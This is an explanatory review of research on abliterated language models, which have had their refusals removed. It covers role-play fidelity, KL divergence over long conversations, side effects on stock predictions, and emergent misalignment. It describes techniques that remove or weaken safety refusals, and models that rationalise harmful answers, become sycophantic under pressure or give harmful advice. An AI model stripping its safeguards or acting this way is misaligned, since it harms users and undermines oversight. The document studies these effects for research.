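The Uncensored General Intelligence (UGI) leaderboard on Hugging Face ranks models partly by how willing they are to answer sensitive questions. According to *Next Leaderboard Update Plans. Open to suggestions*, a post by its maker, the leaderboard had separate scores for willingness, knowledge and writing style at the time.

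One user worked out that the willingness score came from 11 questions, so a single answer moved it by about 0.9 points out of 10. The knowledge score had a more serious problem because almost all its questions were ones a model might refuse, and a refusal earned no credit. An original model would therefore have scored lower than its modified version even if both had the same knowledge. The maker acknowledged this and planned a separate set of questions that gave models no reason to refuse.

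To score writing style, the maker had used machine learning to find which word statistics went with stories they liked, and was considering averaging the scores of ten stories for each model. Averaging would reduce the effect of chance, but the test would still measure how a model writes a story from a single prompt, not how it keeps up a character while someone else steers the plot.

Users made several suggestions that came closer to measuring persona fidelity. One was to tell the model it is a grumpy old professor and ask it to choose among four replies to a student who wants an extension. Another was to measure whether a character's speech stays distinct from the narrator's as a story gets longer. The user who suggested this said that with nearly all models, a varied cast gradually merges into one voice. The maker agreed that staying in character belongs in a good writing leaderboard.

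The professor question is easy to score, but it is a single multiple-choice item, so a model could pick the grumpy reply and still become patient and helpful by the tenth turn. Tracking whether voices stay distinct would come closer to measuring persona drift. Software could do some of this, for example by measuring sentence length and counting unusual words.

### From one reply to a hundred

Testers often cite a small KL divergence as evidence that an edit has changed little besides refusals. For a single choice of token, the divergence is

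KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x)), summed over every possible token x

where P(x) is the probability that the original model gives to token x and Q(x) is the probability that the modified model gives to it. The result is zero if the two models agree exactly. The unit is the nat, which comes from using the natural logarithm.

Suppose a user asks Marta how she trims the lamp. The original model starts its reply with "The" 60% of the time and "I" 40% of the time, while the modified model uses each half the time. The divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02 nats. This difference is small and covers only the first word.

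To extend the measure to a conversation, suppose that the user behaves the same way with both models, so that the same history always leads to the same probabilities for the next message. The probability of a whole conversation is the product of the probabilities of all its messages and replies. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the user's contributions cancel because they are identical for both models. What remains is

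KL(conversation) = E[KL₁] + E[KL₂] + … + E[KLₙ]

KLₜ is the divergence between the two models' replies at turn t, given the conversation so far. E is the average over histories in which the original model wrote the replies.

If every reply adds 0.05 nats of KL divergence between two models, the total after 100 replies is 5 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between the models is at most √(KL/2). This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two models give to any event. If a coin toss decides which model holds a conversation, an ideal reader of the transcript can identify the model with probability (1 + distance)/2.

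| Replies | Total divergence (nats) | √(KL/2) | Upper limit on correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 58% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 40 | 2 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 100 | 5 | 1.58 | 100% |

The bound guarantees that the models are hard to tell apart after one reply, but from the fortieth reply on it is useless because it reaches 1, the largest distance possible. Another bound, √(1 − e^(−KL)), always stays below 1, but at a KL of 5 nats it still allows a distance of up to 0.997.

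Without the guarantee, the models could be easy to tell apart despite the small divergence per reply, though they aren't necessarily. A growing total isn't a sign of drift, because no term in the sum can be negative and the total would rise even if the difference per reply stayed the same. To find out whether the difference per reply grows, researchers would have to compare the terms.

A measurement on single prompts gives at most the first term of the total. If that term is 0.05 nats and each later term is half the one before, the total would never exceed 0.1 nats, but if each is 5% larger than the one before, the total would reach about 130 nats after 100 replies. The later terms also depend on conversation histories quite unlike the test prompts, such as a role-play in which a character has already apologised, repeated herself and described the same scene a dozen times.

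Many published figures cover only part of the first term, because a reply's divergence is a sum over its tokens and many testers, including Abliterlitics, measured only the first token of each reply. Abliterlitics' averages over 100 harmless prompts ranged from about 0.05 to 2.28 nats. These averages hide large differences between prompts. For one version, the average was 0.064 but the median was 0.004, so a small number of prompts produced most of the divergence. The average would understate how much the models differ in long role-plays if those resemble the few high-divergence prompts more than the rest.

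Young also measured whole answers, using both the original model and each edited model to score the original's own answers to 350 harmless prompts. The scores differed by 0.004 to 0.279 nats per token, depending on the edited model. At those rates, a 200-token reply would contribute 0.8 to 56 nats, so the 0.05 in the example assumes a smaller change than Young measured. The conversion is rough because Young used the original's single most likely answer to each prompt, while the formula requires a random sample of answers.

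Across 56 modified models, Young found no correlation between first-token divergence and changes in exam scores (−0.03), but a moderate one for divergence over whole answers (−0.48), where models that diverged more tended to have larger losses. One version of Gemma 4 31B met the study's first-token limit of 0.1 nats but lost 53 points on a programming test.

Even measuring all 100 terms would not show what kind of difference had built up. The difference between two models could reach 5 nats because one more often writes "sea" where the other writes "water", or because one writes about Anton as dead and the other writes a question about when he will visit.

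## Does removing refusals change behaviour where there is nothing to refuse?

Researchers can test whether removing refusals has side effects by giving the original and edited versions of a model a task that neither would refuse. Any difference between the two versions is then a side effect of the edit. The evidence so far suggests that such side effects exist, but nearly all of it comes from single replies.

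### Matched pairs in conversation

Few direct comparisons cover many turns. In December 2025, Richard Young's *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* listed drift over multi-turn conversations among the effects it had not captured and called the stability of abliterated models over thousands of interactions "uncharacterized".

The closest thing to a direct comparison is a forum post, *What happens when we remove safety-conscious refusal tendencies from a model*, which tests an abliterated Gemma and the original in self-chat, where a model talks to a copy of itself. Both copies share a system prompt. One receives an opening message as if from a user, and each reply becomes the other copy's next user message. The post describes the edited model's persona as similar to the original's, but only anecdotally.

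If the two versions' self-chats differ, the cause may be some incidental change that the edit made to the model rather than the loss of refusals. The post calls this the confound hypothesis. Removing a random direction instead of the refusal direction would show how much any edit of this type changes a self-chat. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* used this control for exam scores.

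Self-chat is also a poor guide to conversations with people. Both speakers have the edit, so each copy reads replies that share any small change in its own style. A human user might steer the conversation away from the shared style Ko and Geiping observed between copies of a model, so self-chat could exaggerate a difference that would stay small in ordinary use.

### 21,600 stock calls

Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, had four models play the research director of an investment fund and predict whether a company's shares would rise or fall over the coming weeks. The models were Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3 30B and abliterated versions of each, made by the same editor. Each model judged 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange in each of 18 weeks between March and July 2026, and answered every prompt five times. This gave 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in all.

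Every model read the same material, mainly four analysts' briefs and the transcript of a debate between experts assigned to argue for or against the shares. Other models had written all of it beforehand. Besides the prediction, the director had to give a time horizon, reasons, risks, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a "confession", meaning one honest sentence against its own decision.

Weekly share price movements are nearly random, so no model could do well through skill. Fafuła chose the task because any consistent difference between two versions of a model must then reflect an inclination. The two original models never refused in 10,800 decisions.

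| Change after abliteration | Gemma | Qwen | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions that shares will rise | +12.2 points (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 points (5.0 to 9.7) | Preregistered, confirmed |
| Decisions with confidence of 0.45 or less | None in either version | −0.15 points | Preregistered, not confirmed |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of confession | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 | Exploratory, because the word list came late |
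| Length of confession | +4.0 words | +7.4 words | Exploratory |
| Average stated confidence | −0.008 | +0.109 | Exploratory |
| Decisions with a one-week horizon | −0.24 points | −42.0 points | Exploratory |

A preregistered result is one the researcher predicted in writing before collecting the data, so they can't pick out whatever looks striking afterwards. Only the rise in optimism was a preregistered result. For Gemma, the edited director would predict a rise for about seven more of the 60 companies each week than the original would.

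The market's rise over most of the period can't explain the gap, because both versions received the same news. The edited models were also more optimistic in weeks when the market fell, by 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. They did not become better at investing: the edited Gemma did better than the original in rising weeks and worse in falling ones, as expected from betting on a rise more often.

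The exploratory results are harder to interpret. Fafuła describes the longer confessions as self-justification, but the confession is where the director argues against its own decision, so a longer one might equally be more self-critical. The finding on uncertainty words depends on which words are counted. The edited models used fewer words such as "risk" and "doubt" but more concessions such as "although" and "despite". When both kinds are counted, Gemma's score rises slightly and Qwen's still falls. The preregistration required a fixed word list before the run, but Fafuła drew one up only afterwards.

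Longer sentences also lower the rate of uncertainty words per 100 words, even when the number of uncertainty words stays the same. If the original confessions averaged 20 words, the extra length of the edited ones would by itself lower Gemma's rate from 3.68 to about 3.1, which is well over half of the fall that Fafuła measured. It would lower Qwen's rate from 3.46 to about 2.5, still far above the measured 1.29. The evidence for a loss of uncertainty words therefore looks stronger for Qwen than for Gemma.

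Stated confidence went down in one pair and up in the other. Gemma's average barely moved, but the share of its decisions made with confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%. Fafuła chose that cut-off after finding that the preregistered one included almost no decisions. But the edited Gemma was no less decisive in practice. In all four models, the five answers to the same prompt agreed in 91 to 95% of cases. A model's stated confidence can evidently change without a matching change in what it does, which is a reason to score a character's decisions as well as its tone.

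### Disinhibition or damage?

Fafuła attributes the changes to unintended damage to an unrelated part of the model's decision-making, and rejects the explanation that the edit let the model speak more freely and released optimism that safety training had held back. The original models never refused the task, so the edit had no refusals to remove. Disinhibition should also make every model more confident, but Gemma became slightly less confident.

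A model can hold back without refusing, which weakens the argument about refusals. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) compared an original model with its abliterated version on court documents. The original sometimes left out crucial details of an offence that the abliterated version kept. Counting refusals would not have revealed this softening. Stock predictions also resemble professional advice, which models are trained to decline, so a director that answers every time might still answer more cautiously than it would without that training.

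The argument about confidence rules out only a simple version of disinhibition. Gemma's average confidence fell by less than a hundredth of the scale, and Qwen was already so confident that almost none of its decisions had a confidence of 0.60 or less. Both pairs also showed more optimism, more words and fewer expressions of uncertainty, which is roughly what one would expect from a model that had lost some restraint.

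Another matched pair gives some support to the idea of release. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers added an internal direction for a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of the injections, and 63.8% once its refusal direction was removed. The share of injections it both detected and correctly named rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. False alarms rose much less than detections, from zero to 7.3%, whereas an edit that only made the model answer yes more often would have raised both by similar amounts. Four other models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern.

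The researchers hypothesise that refusal training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states, which hides an ability they already have. To test this, they trained models on pairs of answers that favoured affirming such states over denying them, and detection rose again. The task is therefore a less clean test than the stock predictions, because the original model's "no" may itself be a mild refusal. The results still suggest that the edit can change how a model answers harmless questions about itself, which role-play users often ask. But the gain may not carry over to characters. When the researchers had the unedited Gemma write a scene in which an AI reports its internal state, it reported detecting injections that had not happened.

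Release and damage could both contribute to the change, and a random edit of the same size, which Fafuła did not include, would help to separate them. If the random edit also made the research director more optimistic, the refusal direction would have little to do with the result. Measuring how active the refusal direction is while the original model makes its predictions would also help. The distinction matters less to someone choosing a model to talk to, because either way the edited model behaves differently on a task that the original never refused.

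Not every harmless task shows a difference. On legal translations, abliteration lowered average quality by only 0.01 to 0.09 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge. This is compatible with the stock results, because a translator's own inclinations have little influence when there is a text to follow, whereas a director with balanced evidence must lean one way or the other. Role-play is closer to the director's task, since a character usually has more than one reasonable reply.

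Fafuła's results come from one editor, whose exact procedure is not fully public, and from one role, in Polish. The ranges in the table cover only variation between weeks. With only two pairs, the variation between editors or models is largely unknown. Fafuła acknowledges that the optimism may be a general cheerfulness or agreeableness unrelated to finance. Each decision was a single reply to a fresh prompt, so the director never faced the consequences of an earlier prediction.

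### Why an edit to refusals might spread

Refusing a harmful request and admitting ignorance both mean withholding an answer, and models seem to handle them in partly the same way. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of four matched requests. One request in each set is unanswerable, such as asking how to find an invented person's phone number. Another is unsafe, such as asking how to find a real person's private number. The other two are nearly identical to these, one matching each, but a model can properly answer them.

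The researchers computed a knowledge direction and a safety direction by comparing the refused requests with their twins, using much the same method as Arditi and colleagues. They did this in three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and in a version of each with extra refusal training. The cosine similarity between the two directions, at the layer where they were most alike, was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models.

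This overlap suggests how much removing one kind of refusal might weaken another. If two directions have a cosine similarity of c, removing one leaves √(1 − c²) of the other's length. At that layer, deleting the safety direction would leave about 61 to 72% of the knowledge direction's length. Refusals based on ignorance should therefore weaken but not disappear. Joad and colleagues likewise found that other kinds of refusal partly survive the removal of the safety direction. The geometry can't predict the behaviour exactly, because a model may need only part of a direction to refuse, or may rely on other layers.

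The overlap between safety refusals and refusals of unanswerable requests is also uneven. Son and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell unsafe requests from their safe counterparts, then used it to tell unanswerable requests from answerable ones. It was right 80 to 86% of the time. A classifier trained on answerability and tested on safety was right only 58 to 63% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The researchers infer that a shared mechanism first triggers the refusal, and the model's last layers then determine the grounds for it. Safety refusals seem to depend more on the shared mechanism, which an edit aimed at safety would be most likely to damage.

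In their experiments on behaviour, adding either direction made models decline questions they would otherwise answer, with a much larger effect in Llama than in Gemma. The experiments did not test whether removing a direction made models less willing to admit ignorance. The study also kept only those sets in which all six models refused and answered as intended, so the overlap might differ for borderline questions.

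When Joad and colleagues added each of their eleven refusal directions in turn, the models refused at broadly similar rates but in different styles. A direction taken from requests that treat the model as human led to refusals stressing that the model was not human, and one taken from incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion. An edit that damaged the internal features shared by all these refusals could also affect how a model hedges, asks what the user means or says it doesn't know.

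This is a plausible explanation for why refusal ablation reduces uncertainty words, but nobody has traced the mechanism in the stock-predicting models. Fafuła proposes checking whether each model's refusal direction overlaps with a direction for optimism or caution. If the overlap had opposite signs in Gemma and Qwen, it might explain why one model became more confident and the other less.

In role-play, the most likely problem is that a character answers questions she shouldn't be able to answer. An edit that weakened knowledge refusals might make Marta explain satellites, or invent a name when the user asks about a ship the story has never mentioned. The invented name would then be part of the conversation history, and she would have to remember it.

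### Pleasing the user is a separate matter

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. Removing a model's refusals does not necessarily make it more sycophantic. Edited models' lower TruthfulQA scores are not evidence that it does, because that test contains no user to please.

Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, changed how sycophantic models were and measured the effect on refusals. They trained three Qwen3.5 models, of 2, 9 and 35 billion parameters, on a mixture of flattering and ordinary answers. In some runs, they added a feature linked to sycophancy to the model's activations during training. The feature was meant to supply the sycophancy so that the model would learn less of it. They stopped adding it before testing, then measured sycophancy on 400 harmless or mixed prompts and refusals on 296 plainly harmful requests.

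The method reduced sycophancy but had no consistent effect on refusals. In the largest model, the share of sycophantic answers was 53.5 points lower than after ordinary training on the same flattering examples, while the refusal rate was only 1.7 points higher. In the smallest model, sycophancy was 43.0 points lower and the refusal rate 7.1 points lower. Reversing the sign of the feature made all three models more sycophantic and barely changed their refusal rates.

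The two behaviours were more closely linked when the user applied pressure. The researchers repeated the harmful requests with an added line that expressed praise, trust, dependence or disappointment to urge the model to comply. Ordinary training on flattering answers lowered refusals of these requests by 7.8 points in the smallest model, 25.3 in the middle one and 27.7 in the largest. The versions with the added feature regained 17.6, 14.5 and 26.4 points. Some of these versions came from exploratory adjustments to the training, so the size of the recovery is less certain than the size of the loss.

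Wang and colleagues found that refusals and sycophancy can change separately. They did not measure sycophancy after removing refusals, which is the change that matters for an abliterated model. Because a model that refuses nothing might still tell a user that his business plan is bad, each model in a matched pair needs separate scores for direct refusals, refusals under pressure and agreement with false but harmless claims.

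The pressure in this experiment was a single line, with no conversation before it. In a long conversation, pressure can build up over many turns, as when a user tells Marta for the third time that her lamp is electric and adds that he thought she trusted him. Her earlier denials are also in the history, and they could either help her stay firm or give her something to apologise for.

### What a small shift could do over many turns

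Fafuła's directors started afresh with every decision, so their results can't show how a small shift affects the rest of a conversation. That effect has not yet been measured, so we can only reason about it.

Suppose that a judge rates how hopeful each of Marta's replies is, from 0 to 100, and that the edited version's first reply scores 2 points higher than the original's. The edit is in the weights, so it acts again on every reply. The replies already in the history may add to the difference or reduce it. A simple way to write this is

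dₜ = s + r × dₜ₋₁

where dₜ is the gap between the two versions at turn t, s is the 2 points that the edit adds each time, and r is the fraction of the previous gap that carries over.

| Carry-over (r) | Gap at turn 1 | Gap at turn 10 | Gap at turn 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5, partly self-correcting | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0, constant | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8, compounding up to a limit | 2 | 8.9 | 10 |
| 1, compounding without a limit | 2 | 20 | 80 |

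If the shift is constant, Marta is a little more hopeful throughout, and a single-reply test already measures the whole effect. Over forty turns, she might still make a few more rash promises than the original would, simply because she has more chances to make them than in a single reply.

The shift would compound if each hopeful reply made the next one more likely. For example, Marta might say that the fog will lift by noon, then that the boats can leave early, and then that nobody needs to keep watch. A cautious reply would then contradict what she has already said. A test of only the first turn would miss most of this difference, even with a carry-over of 0.8.

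The gap would narrow if events in the story countered it. For example, the user might reply that a boat has not returned, which would make a grim answer natural for either version. In this simple model the gap doesn't close completely, because the edit adds 2 points again at every turn. It could close if the story left so little room for choice that s itself shrank, much as a source text limits a translator.

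The carry-over probably varies with the kind of conversation, just as Li and colleagues found that a model's earlier replies help on some tasks and harm on others. The starting shift can also go in opposite directions in different models, as it did for confidence in Gemma and Qwen. Even if both had the same carry-over, a long conversation could leave one edited model more hesitant than its original and the other more confident.

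## Does safety training weaken role-play, and does removing refusals help?

Models play villains less convincingly than heroes, but the evidence doesn't establish that safety training is the cause, or that removing refusals would help. Safety training teaches a model not to deceive or threaten people, and a good villain does both. Some researchers have concluded that this training makes models poor at playing villains. If they are right, removing a model's refusals might make it a better actor.

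### Eight hundred heroes and villains

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, built a benchmark called Moral RolePlay from scenes in fiction. It has 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. The levels are paragons such as Jean Valjean, flawed but good characters, egoists, and villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. The researchers had to balance the levels because villains made up only 2.6% of the roughly 54,600 portrayals in their full collection.

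Each model receives a description of the character and the scene, along with an instruction to perform as an expert actor, and continues the story. A judge model then looks for places where the character's words, actions or thoughts contradict its traits, and rates the severity of each from 1 to 5. The score is

S = 5 − 0.5 × D − 0.1 × Dₘ + 0.15 × T

where D is the sum of the severities, Dₘ is the largest one, and T is the number of times the character speaks. The last term compensates for the extra chances to slip in a longer dialogue.

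In one scene, Maeve, a manipulative fairy queen, tries to get into a rival's tower. The judge deducted 5 points from Claude Opus 4.1's Maeve for giving away the location of a key and 3 for snarling with rage. If she spoke six times, she would score 5 − 0.5 × 8 − 0.1 × 5 + 0.15 × 6 = 1.4. GLM-4.6's Maeve lost 4 points for one reckless provocation and would score 3.5 with the same number of lines.

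Across all the models, the average score fell from 3.21 for paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between the flawed but good characters and the egoists. Models apparently do worse at playing self-serving characters, even ones who wish nobody harm. Neither rewording the prompt nor letting the models reason before they wrote made much difference.

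Hypocrisy, deceitfulness and selfishness had the largest penalties among villains' negative traits. Yi and colleagues say that models often replace cunning with open aggression. In the tower scene, for example, Claude turned a battle of wits into a shouting match. The researchers suggest that safety training discourages deceptive language more than plain aggression.

### Is safety training the cause?

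The study compares different models, so it can't show what would happen if one model lost its safety training. It also doesn't measure how much safety training each model had. The researchers point to the Claude models, which have a reputation for strong safety training and rank much lower at playing villains than as general chatbots. But with reasoning switched off, scores fell by similar amounts from paragons to villains for Claude Opus 4.1 (0.75 points) and Grok 4 Fast (0.72 points), which the researchers don't single out as strongly safety-trained.

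Safety training does not easily explain some results for individual traits. Among the ten most common traits, loyalty had the highest penalty at every moral level. Loyal paragons had an average penalty of 3.43, higher than the 3.33 for cruel villains, although safety training gives a model no obvious reason to avoid loyalty. Kate in *East of Eden* and Lilith in *City of Glass* are both listed as malicious, cruel, selfish and manipulative, yet Kate's average penalty was 3.70 and Lilith's was 1.89.

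The scoring formula could also explain part of the gap. Four extra lines of dialogue add 0.6 points, about as much as the whole gap between paragons and villains. If models gave villains fewer lines than paragons, villains would score lower even with the same number of lapses. Villains also have slightly more listed traits than paragons (about 6.8 each against 6.2), which gives the judge more traits to check for contradictions.

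Another explanation is that stories in the training text favour good characters. *The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) applies this explanation to the villain results and also treats safety training as a product of such text. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) found that relationships in science-fiction stories by language models were more positive than those in stories by people. This tendency would produce weak villains whether it came from the training text or from later training.

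A character's fame may also affect scores. In *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (2026), a judge preferred models' performances when the prompt named the character than when the name was hidden, apparently because the models had memorised something about the characters. Moral RolePlay gives the names, so its heroes could score higher partly because models know them better.

The habits of the default assistant may also weaken role-play. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) argues that post-training makes models articulate, knowledgeable and accommodating, and that this manner is hard for them to drop. An accommodating Maeve would give away the key whether or not the model had learned to refuse anything.

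Refusal ablation wouldn't remove most of the causes these explanations propose. In the tower scene, for example, Claude didn't refuse to play Maeve. If it played her badly because it can't write subtle dialogue, removing refusals wouldn't fix that.

Experiments inside a single model give the safety explanation some support. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), researchers gave a model an evil persona and strengthened an internal direction that amplifies whichever persona is active. On questions about itself, which gave the model nothing to refuse, this raised a judge's rating of how evil it sounded from 3.14 to 4.9. The rating stayed at the bottom of the scale when the model played its usual assistant. The researchers concluded that the safety-trained character had been dominating the evil one.

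The same change made the model comply with many more harmful requests, which the researchers attribute to the stronger persona. If they are right, a strong default character causes models both to play unconvincing villains and to refuse often, and removing the refusals might leave that character in place. Lu and colleagues likewise made three models more likely to take on other roles by moving their activations away from the assistant end of the Assistant Axis. Zhong and Li's measurements suggest that refusal ablation would barely move a model along that axis.

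A direct test would have the same model play both villains and heroes, with and without its refusals. I found no later study that does this. The heroes are needed because an edit that made every character speak two more lines would raise all the scores by 0.3 points, and in a test with only villains, that increase would look like an improvement in playing villains.

### Training a model to play one character

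Role-play training can weaken refusals. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3 8B Instruct on each of 95 characters. Refusals of harmful requests from the AdvBench test fell from 98.46% to 74.78%, while the average role-play score rose from 19.62 to 27.32. The role-play score measures how much wording a reply shares, in the same order, with a reference answer, so it is weak evidence of whether a character stays consistent over a conversation.

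Some of this loss may have little to do with role-play, since fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals. But refusal rates also clearly depended on the character. The model trained as the murderer Freddy Krueger refused 23.5% of harmful requests and the one trained as Gaston refused 44.7%, compared with 88.9% for Stephen Hawking and 94.0% for Queen Catherine. The gaps between the first two characters and the last two are at least 44 points, well above the 26 points that Cao and colleagues saw from a change of random seed.

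Zhao and colleagues proposed a remedy called SaRFT, for safety-aware role-play fine-tuning, which treats risky training examples differently from the rest. To find them, it compares how probable each reply is under three conditions: with no system prompt, with a prompt describing the character, and with a prompt that adds unsafe instructions. The scores are

role score = ln(P(reply with character prompt) / P(reply with no prompt))

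unsafe score = ln(P(reply with unsafe prompt) / P(reply with no prompt))

and the method flags an example if its unsafe score is higher. Suppose a reply has a probability of 0.01 with no prompt, 0.02 with the character prompt and 0.03 with the unsafe one. Its scores are 0.69 and 1.10, so the method flags it. The probability with no prompt appears in both scores and cancels out, so the rule amounts to asking which of the two prompts makes the reply more likely.

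The model still trains on every example, but a KL divergence penalty also keeps its output probabilities close to the original model's on the flagged ones. The method flagged about 40% of the examples for Freddy Krueger and about 20% for Hawking. The table gives averages over ten characters, with refusals averaged over three tests of harmful requests.

| Model | Role-play score, original | After ordinary training | After SaRFT | Harmful requests refused, original (%) | After ordinary training (%) | After SaRFT (%) |
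|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 21.5 | 26.6 | 26.9 | 95.1 | 73.0 | 87.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.8 | 26.4 | 26.3 | 94.3 | 81.3 | 92.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.9 | 28.6 | 28.7 | 98.1 | 91.4 | 95.2 |

SaRFT recovered more than half of the lost refusals in all three models, with almost no drop in the role-play score. Much of the benefit seems to come from the penalty itself. When the researchers applied it to the same number of randomly chosen examples, Llama refused 82.9% of harmful requests, achieving about 70% of SaRFT's improvement over ordinary training. Choosing the examples by the two scores produced the rest of the improvement and a slightly higher role-play score.

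Models trained with SaRFT refused more than models given ordinary training and matched the reference answers just as well, so the gain in role-play didn't depend on losing refusals. But the role-play score is based on shared wording, so a model could easily play a villain more convincingly without scoring higher. A model that refused too much would also score well on the safety tests.

Role-play training can strengthen refusals if the data include them. In the *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model's score on adversarial safety prompts rose from 42.5 to 73.5 after fine-tuning on role-play, which the report attributes to refusals learned from that data. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) trains a model to adopt a safe role as a defence against jailbreaks.

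Changing a model's refusals can also alter the rest of its character. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b a character with five rules, which included avoiding harm, being honest, favouring America and preferring certain cheeses. They then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests written in a particular style. By the end, it gave harmful answers to such requests nearly as often as a model given the same rewards but no character training. Its tendency to lie barely rose, but rewarding it for breaking its rules often weakened its preference for America.

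The character also changed how it justified itself. Before 92% of its harmful answers, it reasoned that its rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv was "just a small weapon". The model without character training did this before 34% of its harmful answers. A test that only asked the character to state its rules might not reveal any problem. Refusal ablation involves no such reward, so it might not produce these excuses, but the results from Khursheed and colleagues are a reason to test what a character does as well as what it says.

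### When characters lose their nuance

Fine-tuning on harmful data may damage a model's ability to play characters. The broadly harmful behaviour that can result, known as emergent misalignment, is usually explained as the assistant shifting towards a darker character. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that the model's ability to tell characters apart also deteriorates, which they call persona-model collapse.

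They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3 235B and Qwen3.5 397B on insecure code, and trained a control version of each the same way on secure code. Every version played 100 personas, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. As each persona, it rated each of 30 statements about morality ten times on a scale from 0 to 5, which gave about 30,000 ratings per version.

Training on insecure code made the ratings more extreme. In GPT-4o, the share of ratings at 0 or 5 rose from 19% to 73% after insecure code and to 48% after secure code. In all four model families, the KL divergence from the original model's distribution of ratings was 3.0 to 5.2 times as large after insecure code as after secure code.

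The researchers also measured susceptibility and robustness. Susceptibility is the standard deviation of the personas' average ratings on a question, averaged over all the questions. Robustness is 1 divided by the average standard deviation when one persona answers the same question repeatedly. After fine-tuning on insecure code, susceptibility rose by 70% on average and robustness fell by 75%, so a persona's repeated answers varied about four times as much. But robustness also fell by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code, so most of the instability came from fine-tuning in general.

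Higher susceptibility means that the personas' average ratings moved further apart, but some characters can still have become less distinct from each other. Suppose three characters rate a statement 1, 2 and 4 before training, and 0, 0 and 5 after it. The standard deviation rises from about 1.2 to 2.4, but the first two characters now give the same answer. Susceptibility alone therefore can't show collapse, and evidence for collapse must come from the loss of intermediate ratings and from the model's internal states.

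For the internal evidence, Costa and Vicente gave the three versions of Qwen3 1,000 persona prompts and recorded the activations at every layer. They summarised how many directions the personas varied along with the participation ratio,

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the amount of variation along one direction. If four directions carry equal variation, the ratio is 4. If one direction carries 97% and three others carry 1% each, it is about 1.06. At the last layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower in the insecure version than in the original, and most of that fall was absent from the secure version. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference between the insecure and secure versions was only about half a percentage point.

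This internal evidence comes from one training run per version of Qwen3, and both kinds of training damaged the model. On a scale from 0 to 100, the coherence of its ordinary answers fell from 98.8 to 51.2 after training on insecure code and to 45.6 after training on secure code. GPT-4o provides clearer evidence because its coherence stayed above 95. All its versions also answered 300 out of 300 simple table look-ups correctly, so they could still follow the rating instructions. On a personality questionnaire, GPT-4o's susceptibility rose by 88% after insecure code and 1% after secure code. None of the four model families showed a statistically detectable loss on MMLU, the general knowledge exam, after insecure code.

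These results may not apply to refusal ablation, which doesn't train the model on harmful answers that could teach it a malicious character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It scored 7% for misalignment because of a few narrow failures, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but showed no general misalignment. After training on incorrect answers, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version. The incorrect answers seem to matter more than whether the model refuses. But a model that never learned refusals may differ from one that had them removed, and the study didn't measure how well either played characters.

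The effect of harmful fine-tuning on a model's persona depends on the training data. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained versions of Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data, then asked each version whether a description of an aligned or a misaligned AI fitted it better. The versions trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned AI at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, security or legal data always chose the aligned AI, though they also gave many harmful answers. If the choice of data can reverse how a model describes itself, results from harmful fine-tuning are a poor guide to the effects of an edit that uses no training.

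Removing refusals may still have side effects. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) trained two 7-billion-parameter models to stop refusing in one area and found that refusals also fell in unrelated areas, such as requests involving bias. They measured refusals, not how well the models played characters, but their result suggests that removing one kind of refusal can reduce others.

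### Characters who should say no

Good role-play often requires a character to withhold something. A guard keeps the gate shut, Marta says she has never heard of satellites, and a villain turns down a bribe. Removing a model's refusals could make its characters worse at all of these, even if it made them more menacing. RoleMRC already includes questions that a character should decline, so comparing a model's scores with and without its refusals could test this.

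The prediction is plausible because Son and colleagues found that refusals of unsafe and unanswerable requests share much of one internal direction. It may still be wrong, because the model has information that Marta lacks when she says she doesn't know what a satellite is. *CHARM* (2026), a role-play benchmark, treats the character's knowledge, not the model's, as the limit that matters. The model might produce Marta's "no" as dialogue, through a different mechanism from the one it uses to decline requests as an assistant, in which case ablation could leave her ignorance intact.

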